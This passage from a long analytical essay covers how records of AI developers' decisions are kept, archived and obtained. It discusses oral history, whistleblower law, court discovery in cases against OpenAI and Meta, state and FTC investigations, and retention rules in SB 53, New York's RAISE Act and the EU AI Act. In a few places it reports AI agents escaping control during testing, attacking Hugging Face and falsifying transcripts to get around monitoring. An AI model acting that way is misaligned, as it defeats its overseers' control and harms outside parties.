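Prosecutors in Belfast later used two of the tapes against Ivor Bell, whom they accused of encouraging the murder. O'Hara (2019), in *R v Ivor Bell*, refused to admit them. The judge reasoned that the false guarantee had left Bell free to tell the truth, but also to lie, exaggerate and settle scores. The interviewer shared Bell's hostility to the republican politician Gerry Adams and led Bell towards accusations. According to the defence, Bell changed his story on tape after discussions with the recorder off. The committee meant to supervise the project never existed, and a professor who questioned the interviewing in 2001 said he was "frozen out". Prosecutors offered no further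 evidence, and the jury acquitted Bell, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*.

The promise therefore did not protect the speakers, and it helped make the tapes useless in court. The tapes may still have some value for historians. The professor who had raised concerns testified that the recordings he heard in 2001 were flawed but helped explain how young people were drawn into violence. He thought the two tapes in Bell's case were much more compromised.

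### What an archive can promise

US law protects some conversations from disclosure, such as those between lawyers and their clients, but it has no established privilege for archives. George (2013), in *Archives Beyond the Pale*, explains that an archive that receives a subpoena can ask the court to cancel or narrow it, for example because it is too broad or burdensome. If the court refuses, the archive has to comply or face penalties.

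The Oral History Association now tells archives to warn speakers that subpoenas and open-records requests may make some restrictions unenforceable. An honest agreement for an AI interview might read: "We will keep this recording closed until 2046 unless you agree to open it sooner or a court orders us to release it. We will tell you about any demand for it if the law allows, and will oppose demands that are too broad." The archive can also promise to encrypt the files and limit which staff have access to them, but it cannot promise that a speaker will never be sued over what they said.

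In a civil lawsuit, interviews about AI might be better protected than the Belfast tapes were. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), the same appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. Torruella cites that case for the rule that courts must weigh the need for the evidence against the harm to research. But the professors were writing a book, and a court might give less protection to interviews recorded only for an archive. Anyone who may have committed a crime should consult their own lawyer before being interviewed.

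### Existing oral histories of AI

The Charles Babbage Institute, a computing history archive at the University of Minnesota, interviewed Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Allen Newell, three founders of AI research, between 1989 and 1991. These interviews are good sources on the early university laboratories and their military funding, but they predate OpenAI by more than two decades. The Computer History Museum would be a good archive for newer interviews, which could include people other than the industry leaders in *The Scaling Era*.

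The people who handle alerts, build training environments and run safety tests have spoken mostly to reporters and investigators. Other researchers don't have access to the interviews behind the New York Times account of the GPT-4o update or to those behind the METR and Redwood report. Reporters and investigators could ask their sources now whether they would let their interviews be deposited in an archive later.

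### Whom to interview, and when

Interviewers should start with the documents when listing people to approach. For the Hugging Face incident, the list would include the staff who gave the advice of 27 June, whoever approved the restart of 7 July, the leaders who did not know about the message board, the team that ran the test, and the responders at Hugging Face. Interviewers who waited for volunteers would probably hear too much from executives with a reputation to defend and former employees with a grievance. The archive should also record who refused to be interviewed.

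The best time for a first interview is within a few weeks of the decision, before the outcome is clear or the official report comes out. A second could follow about five years later, or after the person has left the company. The early interview would be better evidence of what people believed at the time, though they might speak more frankly in the later one. Early interviews carry more legal risk, because a lawsuit is more likely to be under way or about to start.

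The interviewer should be independent of the developer, should not be campaigning against it, and should understand the work well enough to notice an evasive answer. When MIT was planning its programme, the historian Daniel Kevles warned that interviewing for its own sake tends to produce some useful information "and a great many lost opportunities". He advised building the programme around active scholars.

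### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblower laws

A confidentiality agreement typically covers trade secrets and other internal information, so an engineer could break it by describing how a reward worked. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements still discourages people from coming forward, though the committee's chairman is promoting a bill on the subject.

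California's SB 53 overrides such agreements for certain disclosures. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits catastrophic risk to foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

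The law is also narrow in other ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law applies only to employment contracts under California law. Every such employee can report a breach of SB 53, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that involves no breach of the law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group.

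SB 53 protects an employee's disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover disclosures to oral historians, so an engineer who told an interviewer about the two weeks cut from a test schedule would get no protection from SB 53 for doing so. An engineer who knows of a present danger should report it to one of the protected recipients first, because an interview embargoed for twenty years would be released too late to warn anyone.

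Records of internal whistleblower reports could help a later interviewer. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that a company subject to the law must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries. If the company keeps these records, an interviewer can compare a director's memory of a quarter with that quarter's summary.

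A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and it was still before Congress in July 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, it would cover staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but warn that it could exclude both employees who report breaches of state AI laws and outside evaluators contracted to test models. A separate June 2026 draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also contains a section against retaliation.

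Even a strong whistleblower law would not cover most of what a historian wants to know, such as why a team trusted one test more than another, so the developer has to permit staff to discuss it. It could sign a standing waiver that lets current and former staff discuss past decisions with a named archive, under an embargo long enough for the technical secrets to lose their value. The developer could ask the archive to withhold passwords, personal data or dangerous technical details for longer, but it should have no power to remove criticism. Developers can make such exceptions when they want to, as Anthropic did when it agreed that some of its staff may share confidential information with METR.

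## What do lawsuits and subpoenas bring out, and what do they miss?

A court can make a developer's staff answer questions under oath, even if the developer has forbidden them to talk to historians. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony before trial, a stage called discovery. Government investigators can demand similar material with a subpoena, often before suing anyone. Many of the internal messages from AI developers that the public has read came out through discovery or subpoenas.

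### How discovery works

Suppose staff agree in a chat thread to move a model's release to an earlier date, before its safety tests are finished. The model then fails in a way the tests would have caught, and a customer sues over the release.

The developer's duty to preserve evidence begins before a lawsuit is filed, when the company reasonably expects litigation. That might be the day the customer's lawyer first writes, or earlier if staff already know that the failure hurt people. The company then needs a legal hold, an instruction to stop destroying records that may matter. Judge Shira Scheindlin described this duty in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a discrimination case in which a bank's staff had deleted emails. A good hold names the people in the thread, tells them what to keep, and suspends the ninety-day deletion rule for their accounts. If the lawyers leave out the engineer,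 the rule will continue to delete the engineer's private messages.

Once the case is under way, the customer's lawyers send requests for documents. The requests must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case, and the developer normally has 30 days to respond. The two sides usually negotiate whose files to search and which search terms to use. A search for "safety test" would miss the thread if the team called its tests "evals".

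Lawyers also question witnesses in depositions, which are sworn interviews that a court reporter transcribes. Each side can normally take up to ten depositions, each lasting up to seven hours. The customer could ask the head of research what "early results" meant, and could also require the developer to send someone to answer on the company's behalf. That person has to find out beforehand what the company knows, so they can't avoid a question by saying that somebody else handled the matter.

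The developer can withhold communications that sought or gave legal advice, and material it prepared for litigation. It has to list what it withholds in a privilege log so that the customer can challenge the claim of privilege. Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If the engineer emailed a lawyer that the tests were unfinished, the developer may be able to withhold the email, but the engineer still has to answer if asked whether the tests were finished.

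Hiring investigators through a law firm doesn't always protect their work from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A court could face the same question about the experts who worked for OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face incident.

Most of what the two sides exchange stays private. A protective order lets a company mark documents as confidential and limits who may read them. The public generally sees a document only when a lawyer files it with a motion or shows it at trial. The company can still ask the judge to seal it, but then needs a stronger reason, because the public has a right of access to court records.

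### When electronic records are missing

In federal cases, Rule 37(e) governs electronic records that a party should have kept but lost. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, the rule applies when the party failed to take "reasonable steps" to preserve the information and nothing can restore or replace it. The court's powers then depend on whether the loss hurt the other side and whether the party intended that harm.

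| How the developer lost the chat thread | What a federal court can do under the rule |
|---|---|
| A ninety-day rule deleted it before anyone expected a lawsuit | Nothing |
| It disappeared later, despite reasonable precautions | Nothing |
| Staff carelessly deleted it, but a full copy survives elsewhere | Nothing, since the copy replaces it |
| Staff carelessly deleted the only copy, and the loss hurts the customer's case | Repair the harm, for example by letting jurors hear about the deletion |
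| Staff deleted the only copy to keep it from the customer | Tell jurors that they may or must assume it was unfavourable, or even decide the case against the developer |

Since 2015, judges have been able to give jurors the last kind of instruction only when a party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, which Allman (2024) calls "specific intent." Before then, according to *Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, several federal appeals courts allowed it when a party had merely been negligent. The customer would then also have had to show that the loss did some harm. Now a customer who proves intent doesn't have to prove harm separately.

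The change was partly a response to companies that kept far too much because they feared punishment for an honest mistake. It also means that a developer that loses a message through disorganisation risks much less than one that dishonestly deletes the same message. Few people write down that they are deleting something to defeat a lawsuit, so judges usually have to infer intent from the timing, the settings and who chose them, as the judge did with Google's chats in the Epic case. A log of deletions would help an honest company as much as its opponents.

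### Diaries and depositions in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and several OpenAI companies in federal court (Musk, 2024). The complaint made fifteen claims, including false advertising, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Musk mainly alleged that his co-founders had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business.

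Entries from Brockman's 2017 diary became public in the case in January 2026. He wrote them while the founders were arguing with Musk about control of OpenAI and whether to add a for-profit company. In one entry he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". In another he worried that a promise to remain a nonprofit would be a lie if they changed course three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context, and published longer extracts.

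Company retention schedules don't cover private diaries, but discovery could reach Brockman's because he was a defendant and had it. The entries are probably better evidence of his thinking in 2017 than any testimony he could give nine years later, though colleagues who read about them may decide not to keep diaries.

The case also revealed more about Altman's dismissal in 2023 than OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review had. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was on the board at the time, testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, but the lawyers questioning him had a copy. He also testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked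 some of it with the other people involved, which a reader would not have learned from the memo alone.

In her own deposition, Murati recalled Altman telling her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. When she asked the company's top lawyer, his account did not match Altman's. Musk's lawyers mainly wanted this as evidence about Altman's honesty. An investigator of the release would also have wanted to know which tests the board would have reviewed, and who allowed the release without them.

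The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises, but anyone who wants to study that question can still read the exhibits.

OpenAI has also used discovery. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the Midas Project, which had helped compile "The OpenAI Files". The subpoenas covered the groups' funding and their communications about the company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Anyone who builds an outside archive on a frontier developer should expect that the developer's lawyers may ask for their correspondence about it.

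### Book datasets in the copyright cases

Authors and news organisations began suing OpenAI in 2023 for training models on their work without permission. Most of the cases are now being heard together in a federal court in New York. Some concern two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which OpenAI staff made from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website of pirated books. OpenAI used the datasets for early models and deleted them in 2022.

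The reason OpenAI deleted the data could determine what a court can do about it. If the data was deleted because it was no longer needed, and nobody expected a lawsuit, the authors have no remedy under Rule 37(e). If staff were already worried about being sued, OpenAI may have had a duty to preserve the data, and the deletion might also suggest that they knew the copying was illegal.

OpenAI first told the authors that it had deleted the datasets because they were no longer in use. It later argued that its reasons were privileged. Staff had discussed the deletion on Slack in a channel called "excise-libgen", later renamed "project-clear". Magistrate Judge Ona Wang read the messages and, in a November 2025 order, found that most of them didn't ask for legal advice. She also found that OpenAI could not rely on a claim of good faith while withholding the evidence needed to test it. She ordered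 the company to hand over the messages and let the authors question its in-house lawyers. OpenAI challenged the order before the district judge, who could overturn it.

If the engineers deleted Books1 and Books2 because no one was using them, a record dated 2022 saying so would have helped OpenAI much more than its lawyers' explanation three years later.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case in California, produced clearer evidence of who approved a data source. According to an internal memo that became public in January 2025, Meta's AI team received approval to train Llama 3 on LibGen after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. An engineer had written that downloading pirated files on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". Meta wanted to keep much of this sealed, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity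 rather than protect business secrets.

These papers come close to a decision record because they name the source, record an objection, and show the level at which someone approved the source. They do not show what Zuckerberg was told. In his deposition, he said he had not really heard of LibGen. His testimony and the papers' reference to "escalation to MZ" could both be true if staff described the data to him without naming the site, or if "MZ" meant his office. The message or meeting note sent to him would settle the question. Meta won the main part of the case in June 2025, but the memo is still public.

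Training data is too large and too sensitive to hand over, so lawyers for the New York Times searched OpenAI's data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the lawyers' search results, apparently by accident. OpenAI recovered many of the files but not the original folders and file names, so the lawyers could no longer tell where in the training data the newspaper's articles had been. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested.

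### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and the news organisations suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

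The order covered free and paid personal accounts, small-business accounts, and most developers who used the models through OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. Altman argued that conversations with an AI should have protections like those with a lawyer or doctor. One user tried to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused, reasoning that a private company storing data for a lawsuit was not government surveillance. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, so OpenAI stored the deleted chats of millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

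OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the court approved in October. The company could go back to deleting them, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving logs from accounts the news organisations had identified.

The next dispute was about how many chats the news organisations could read. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November, Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected users enough.

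The sample contains conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. It probably can't test the suspicion that led to the first order, because most chats that users deleted in those years were gone before May 2025. It is much better for measuring how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles, since a full sample includes the ordinary conversations needed for comparison.

An investigator could not learn from even 20 million chats who decided to train on those articles. A legal hold on staff messages about training data would be much smaller, and would preserve employees' discussions of their work without also preserving users' chats about their health.

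### The investigations of 2026

OpenAI was under investigation before the Hugging Face incident. In June 2026 a group of states subpoenaed it about the safety of ChatGPT's users, and it told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively". According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the states asked about advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy. The questions about sycophancy could bring out the Slack channel where OpenAI's staff discussed that problem in the GPT-4o update.

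The first demand about the July incident was a letter to Altman, dated 3 August, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven classes of material, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing, and warned of sanctions for spoliation (destroying or losing evidence). The letter was a request rather than a court order, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly say that it did not expect litigation.

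If OpenAI had deleted staff chats after ninety days, the start date of a hold would have determined which messages survived. Messages from 26 May, when a team first noticed a message board, would have been deleted on 24 August. A hold that began with the letter would have started three weeks before then and saved them. Messages from before 5 May would already have been gone, unless OpenAI had started a hold in July.

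The Alabama Attorney General's Office sent OpenAI a formal subpoena, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), on 20 August, with answers due on 14 September. The office made sixteen requests and asked OpenAI to identify everyone involved in the intrusion or the tests that led to it. The subpoena comes much closer than METR's list to what someone investigating human decisions would need. OpenAI has to produce drafts as well as final versions, in the order it kept them. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to say who destroyed it, when, how and why. Someone at the company also has to swear that the search was complete and list the people who carried it out.

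The subpoena also covers data about each file, including when someone last opened it. This could help test a leader's claim not to have seen the finding of 27 June, though a "last opened" date is weak evidence because it changes each time someone opens the file. Some of the instructions suit office paperwork more than AI research. The recipient must produce documents as images of letter-sized pages, which would make a long agent transcript hard to read, although databases may stay in their original form.

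Another request is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. So a company that adopted Rosenbacke and colleagues' form could not promise that only an independent supervisor would see objectors' names. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing, but a junior engineer might still not want to be named.

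California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena demands more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

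On 16 November California sued OpenAI in state court. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI acknowledged these incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

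If the figures are right, investigators learned of at least 53 incidents that the public had not heard about. The difference does not by itself prove concealment, because the two counts may define incidents or group related events differently. A list with a date and short description of each incident would show whether they do.

California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, require the surrender of profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could argue for a much larger count, for example one violation for each person a misleading statement reached. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesman, who said the suit singles the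 company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified and pointed to the reports it has published. The case is at an early stage, and California's rules will govern discovery and missing evidence because Rule 37(e) applies only in federal courts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Walker (2026) reported on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand (a kind of subpoena) of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question top executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

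*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the demands and that OpenAI promised to cooperate. The investigation appears to still be open. If it ends without a case, the public may never see the answers, because federal law keeps most material from such investigations confidential.

### How court files become public archives

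Tobacco litigation produced the best-known archive of corporate misconduct. Minnesota sued the main cigarette companies in 1994 and spent years fighting for their internal files. The companies claimed privilege for many of them, including scientific research they had routed through lawyers. The court ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of these documents, partly because privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud.

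Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in May 1998 on terms that kept their documents open to the public in a Minneapolis depository. That November, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the companies to maintain public websites, at their own expense until 2010, with the documents they had produced in lawsuits. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler extended this requirement after finding that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

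The tobacco companies owned the websites that held their documents, so researchers wanted a copy that somebody else controlled. The University of California, San Francisco, opened an archive in 2002 with money from a foundation that the settlement had created. It now holds more than 14 million documents. Historians have used them to trace how executives privately discussed nicotine and cancer while publicly denying the danger.

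The same university and Johns Hopkins University opened the Opioid Industry Documents Archive in 2021. This archive also depends on settlement terms. The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised the maker of OxyContin on sales, agreed to make its opioid papers public when it settled with 47 states that year. The drug maker Mallinckrodt later released about 1.4 million documents under its own settlement.

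The McKinsey case also shows that people who delete records can be prosecuted. In July 2018 Martin Elling, a senior partner, asked a colleague whether they should do anything "other than eliminating all our documents and emails". The message survived, and in 2025 Elling pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by deleting files about the firm's work for the opioid maker.

A settlement with a frontier developer could have a similar publication clause, and the states investigating OpenAI are in a good position to ask for one. They would need to ask before the case ends, because protective orders often require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents afterwards. Less could be published than in the tobacco cases, because an AI developer's incident file may contain working attacks, passwords and users' conversations, while a cigarette company's forty-year-old memo rarely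 helps anyone do harm. A court could keep those parts sealed and still require the developer to release the related emails and approvals.

### What lawsuits leave out

Lawyers request the evidence they need to win. Musk's claims were about money and control, so his case produced a diary about the nonprofit and only a little about a safety review. The copyright cases reveal where books came from, but their lawyers have little reason to ask how OpenAI rewarded its models for good behaviour. Even California's broad complaint centres on cyberattacks. A release that hurt nobody will probably never lead to a lawsuit, so litigation tends to miss the uneventful decisions that Vaughan found important in the shuttle files. The exhibits that become public are also a biased selection, since each side chooses the messages that most embarrass the other.

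A settlement can end a case before anyone outside it sees the evidence. The parties may have exchanged millions of pages, but the pages that no lawyer filed with the court stay under the protective order. Some settlements also require a party to destroy material. When Anthropic settled with a group of authors in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, unless another legal duty required it to keep them. This is a sensible remedy for the authors, but a sealed copy, or at least a complete list of the files, would be more useful to a historian of training data.

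A court usually cannot obtain records that a company destroyed early enough. Rolah McCabe, an Australian with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's local company in 2001. The trial judge found that the company had destroyed thousands of documents under a retention policy meant to keep them from future plaintiffs, and threw out its defence. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2002, holding that a company may destroy documents before a lawsuit begins unless doing so amounts to an attempt to pervert the course of justice or a similar offence. The state of Victoria later made it a crime to destroy documents that are reasonably likely to be needed in a future case.

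The American duty to preserve evidence starts earlier than the one in that appeal, but it still depends on someone expecting a lawsuit. If a frontier developer deletes chats after ninety days and a model's first serious failure comes a year after its release, the thread about the release date will have been gone for nine months. No judge could punish the company for deleting it if nobody expected a lawsuit at the time.

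## What does the law already require AI developers to keep?

Retention laws can require companies to keep records long before anyone expects a lawsuit. A US stockbroking firm, for example, has to keep its staff's business messages for three years even if no customer ever complains. Frontier AI developers have no similar duty to keep messages, though laws in California and the European Union require them to keep certain documents about their models, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to record who made a decision or who objected to it. A company could delete a chat thread about a model's release date after ninety days without breaking any of them.

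### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

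A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. If it redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years", which is the only retention duty in the law.

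If a developer blacks out the score on a bioweapons test in its published report, it has to keep the score for five years, but not the test questions, the model's answers or the emails in which staff argued about the result. If it leaves the score out altogether, it has redacted nothing and seems to have nothing to keep. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin.

SB 53 gives no official the right to demand the unredacted text. The state's attorney general can still subpoena it under other powers, as California did with OpenAI's records in September. A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. This clause sets no fine for failing to retain unredacted material, and smaller frontier developers face no fines under it.

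The rule about frameworks can be used to enforce record-keeping indirectly. If a large developer's framework promised a signed decision record for every release, the attorney general could sue when the company skipped one. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against making the promise. The rule on false statements gives companies a better incentive to keep records, because it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company using this defence will need evidence of what it knew at the time.

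A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the duty to keep records covers only published documents, so the company doesn't have to keep the underlying assessments. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law also doesn't specify what information about internal use developers must disclose.

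Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. On the state's reporting form, they must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Hugging Face incident probably did not qualify. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify transcripts, but it is debatable whether the incident met the rest of that definition. Even if it did, the developer would not have to state on the form who advised on 27 June that the test could continue.

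### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went much further on records. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act to Governor for Signature*, it would have required developers to record their tests of a model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. An investigator could then have rerun a company's safety tests long after release instead of relying on the company's summary.

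New York dropped the duty to keep test records when it amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with a text close to SB 53, including the same five-year rule for redacted material.

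The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "deploy". In the original New York bill, the word covered using a model as well as offering it to others, so the duty to keep test records might have applied to some models that a company never released. In the final act, it covers only making a model available to third parties.

Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The attorney general would have had a right of access to that copy. An investigator could have used the dated revisions to determine which rules applied on the day of a decision.

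New York's enforcement will be somewhat stronger than California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and large ones can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They must register with the state by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. The new state office that runs the scheme can write further rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident. That passage of the act does not mention retention, so the office might face a legal challenge if it tried to restore the requirement to keep test records. Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

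### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the reasons for a decision. Under Article 53, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must cover, among other things, training methods, data sources, filtering, computing power and test results. It must also include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

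A developer must therefore explain, for example, why it filtered its training data in a certain way. But someone who had no part in the choice could write the explanation months later, and the annex does not require the developer to identify who decided or who disagreed.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which include the most capable models. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft, and document and report serious incidents. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so this requirement applies to them.

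The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. They keep descriptions of safety tests and safeguards for at least as long, and data about serious incidents for at least five years. They also agree to keep track of the key decisions they make when assessing and handling systemic risk. In a report to the AI Office on each model, they explain why the risks are acceptable and how they decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice affected the decision. Charnock and colleagues quote another part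 of this report, which covers how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

If OpenAI had to write such a report for an update like the one to GPT-4o, it would have to describe how it decided to release the update, but it could write "we decided" without naming anyone. The code does not expressly require signatories to record objections from their own staff.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model directly, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with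 $1 million per violation in California.

Another part of the Act sets more detailed record-keeping rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of these systems must prepare technical documentation and keep ongoing records. A frontier developer also has these duties if it sells a high-risk system itself. These records mainly cover how the system works and what it does, so they would reveal little about why the developer trained the underlying model as it did.

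### Whether EU law covered the July incident

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Europe's reporting rules may not cover this model, because the duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market and OpenAI never put this one on the market.

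The text of the Act mostly supports this argument. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so the agents' accidental escape probably doesn't count.

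The research model's origins could weaken the argument. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run, and that anything the same company develops from that run is the same model. If OpenAI built the research model from the same run as a product it sold in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the two were legally one model. A record of which pretraining run each model came from would show whether they shared one.

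If OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, on the European market by July, the duty to document and report serious incidents applied to that model's part in the attack. Under the Code of Practice, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it. The Next Web's argument is probably right about the research model, but OpenAI would still have some EU duties connected with the incident.

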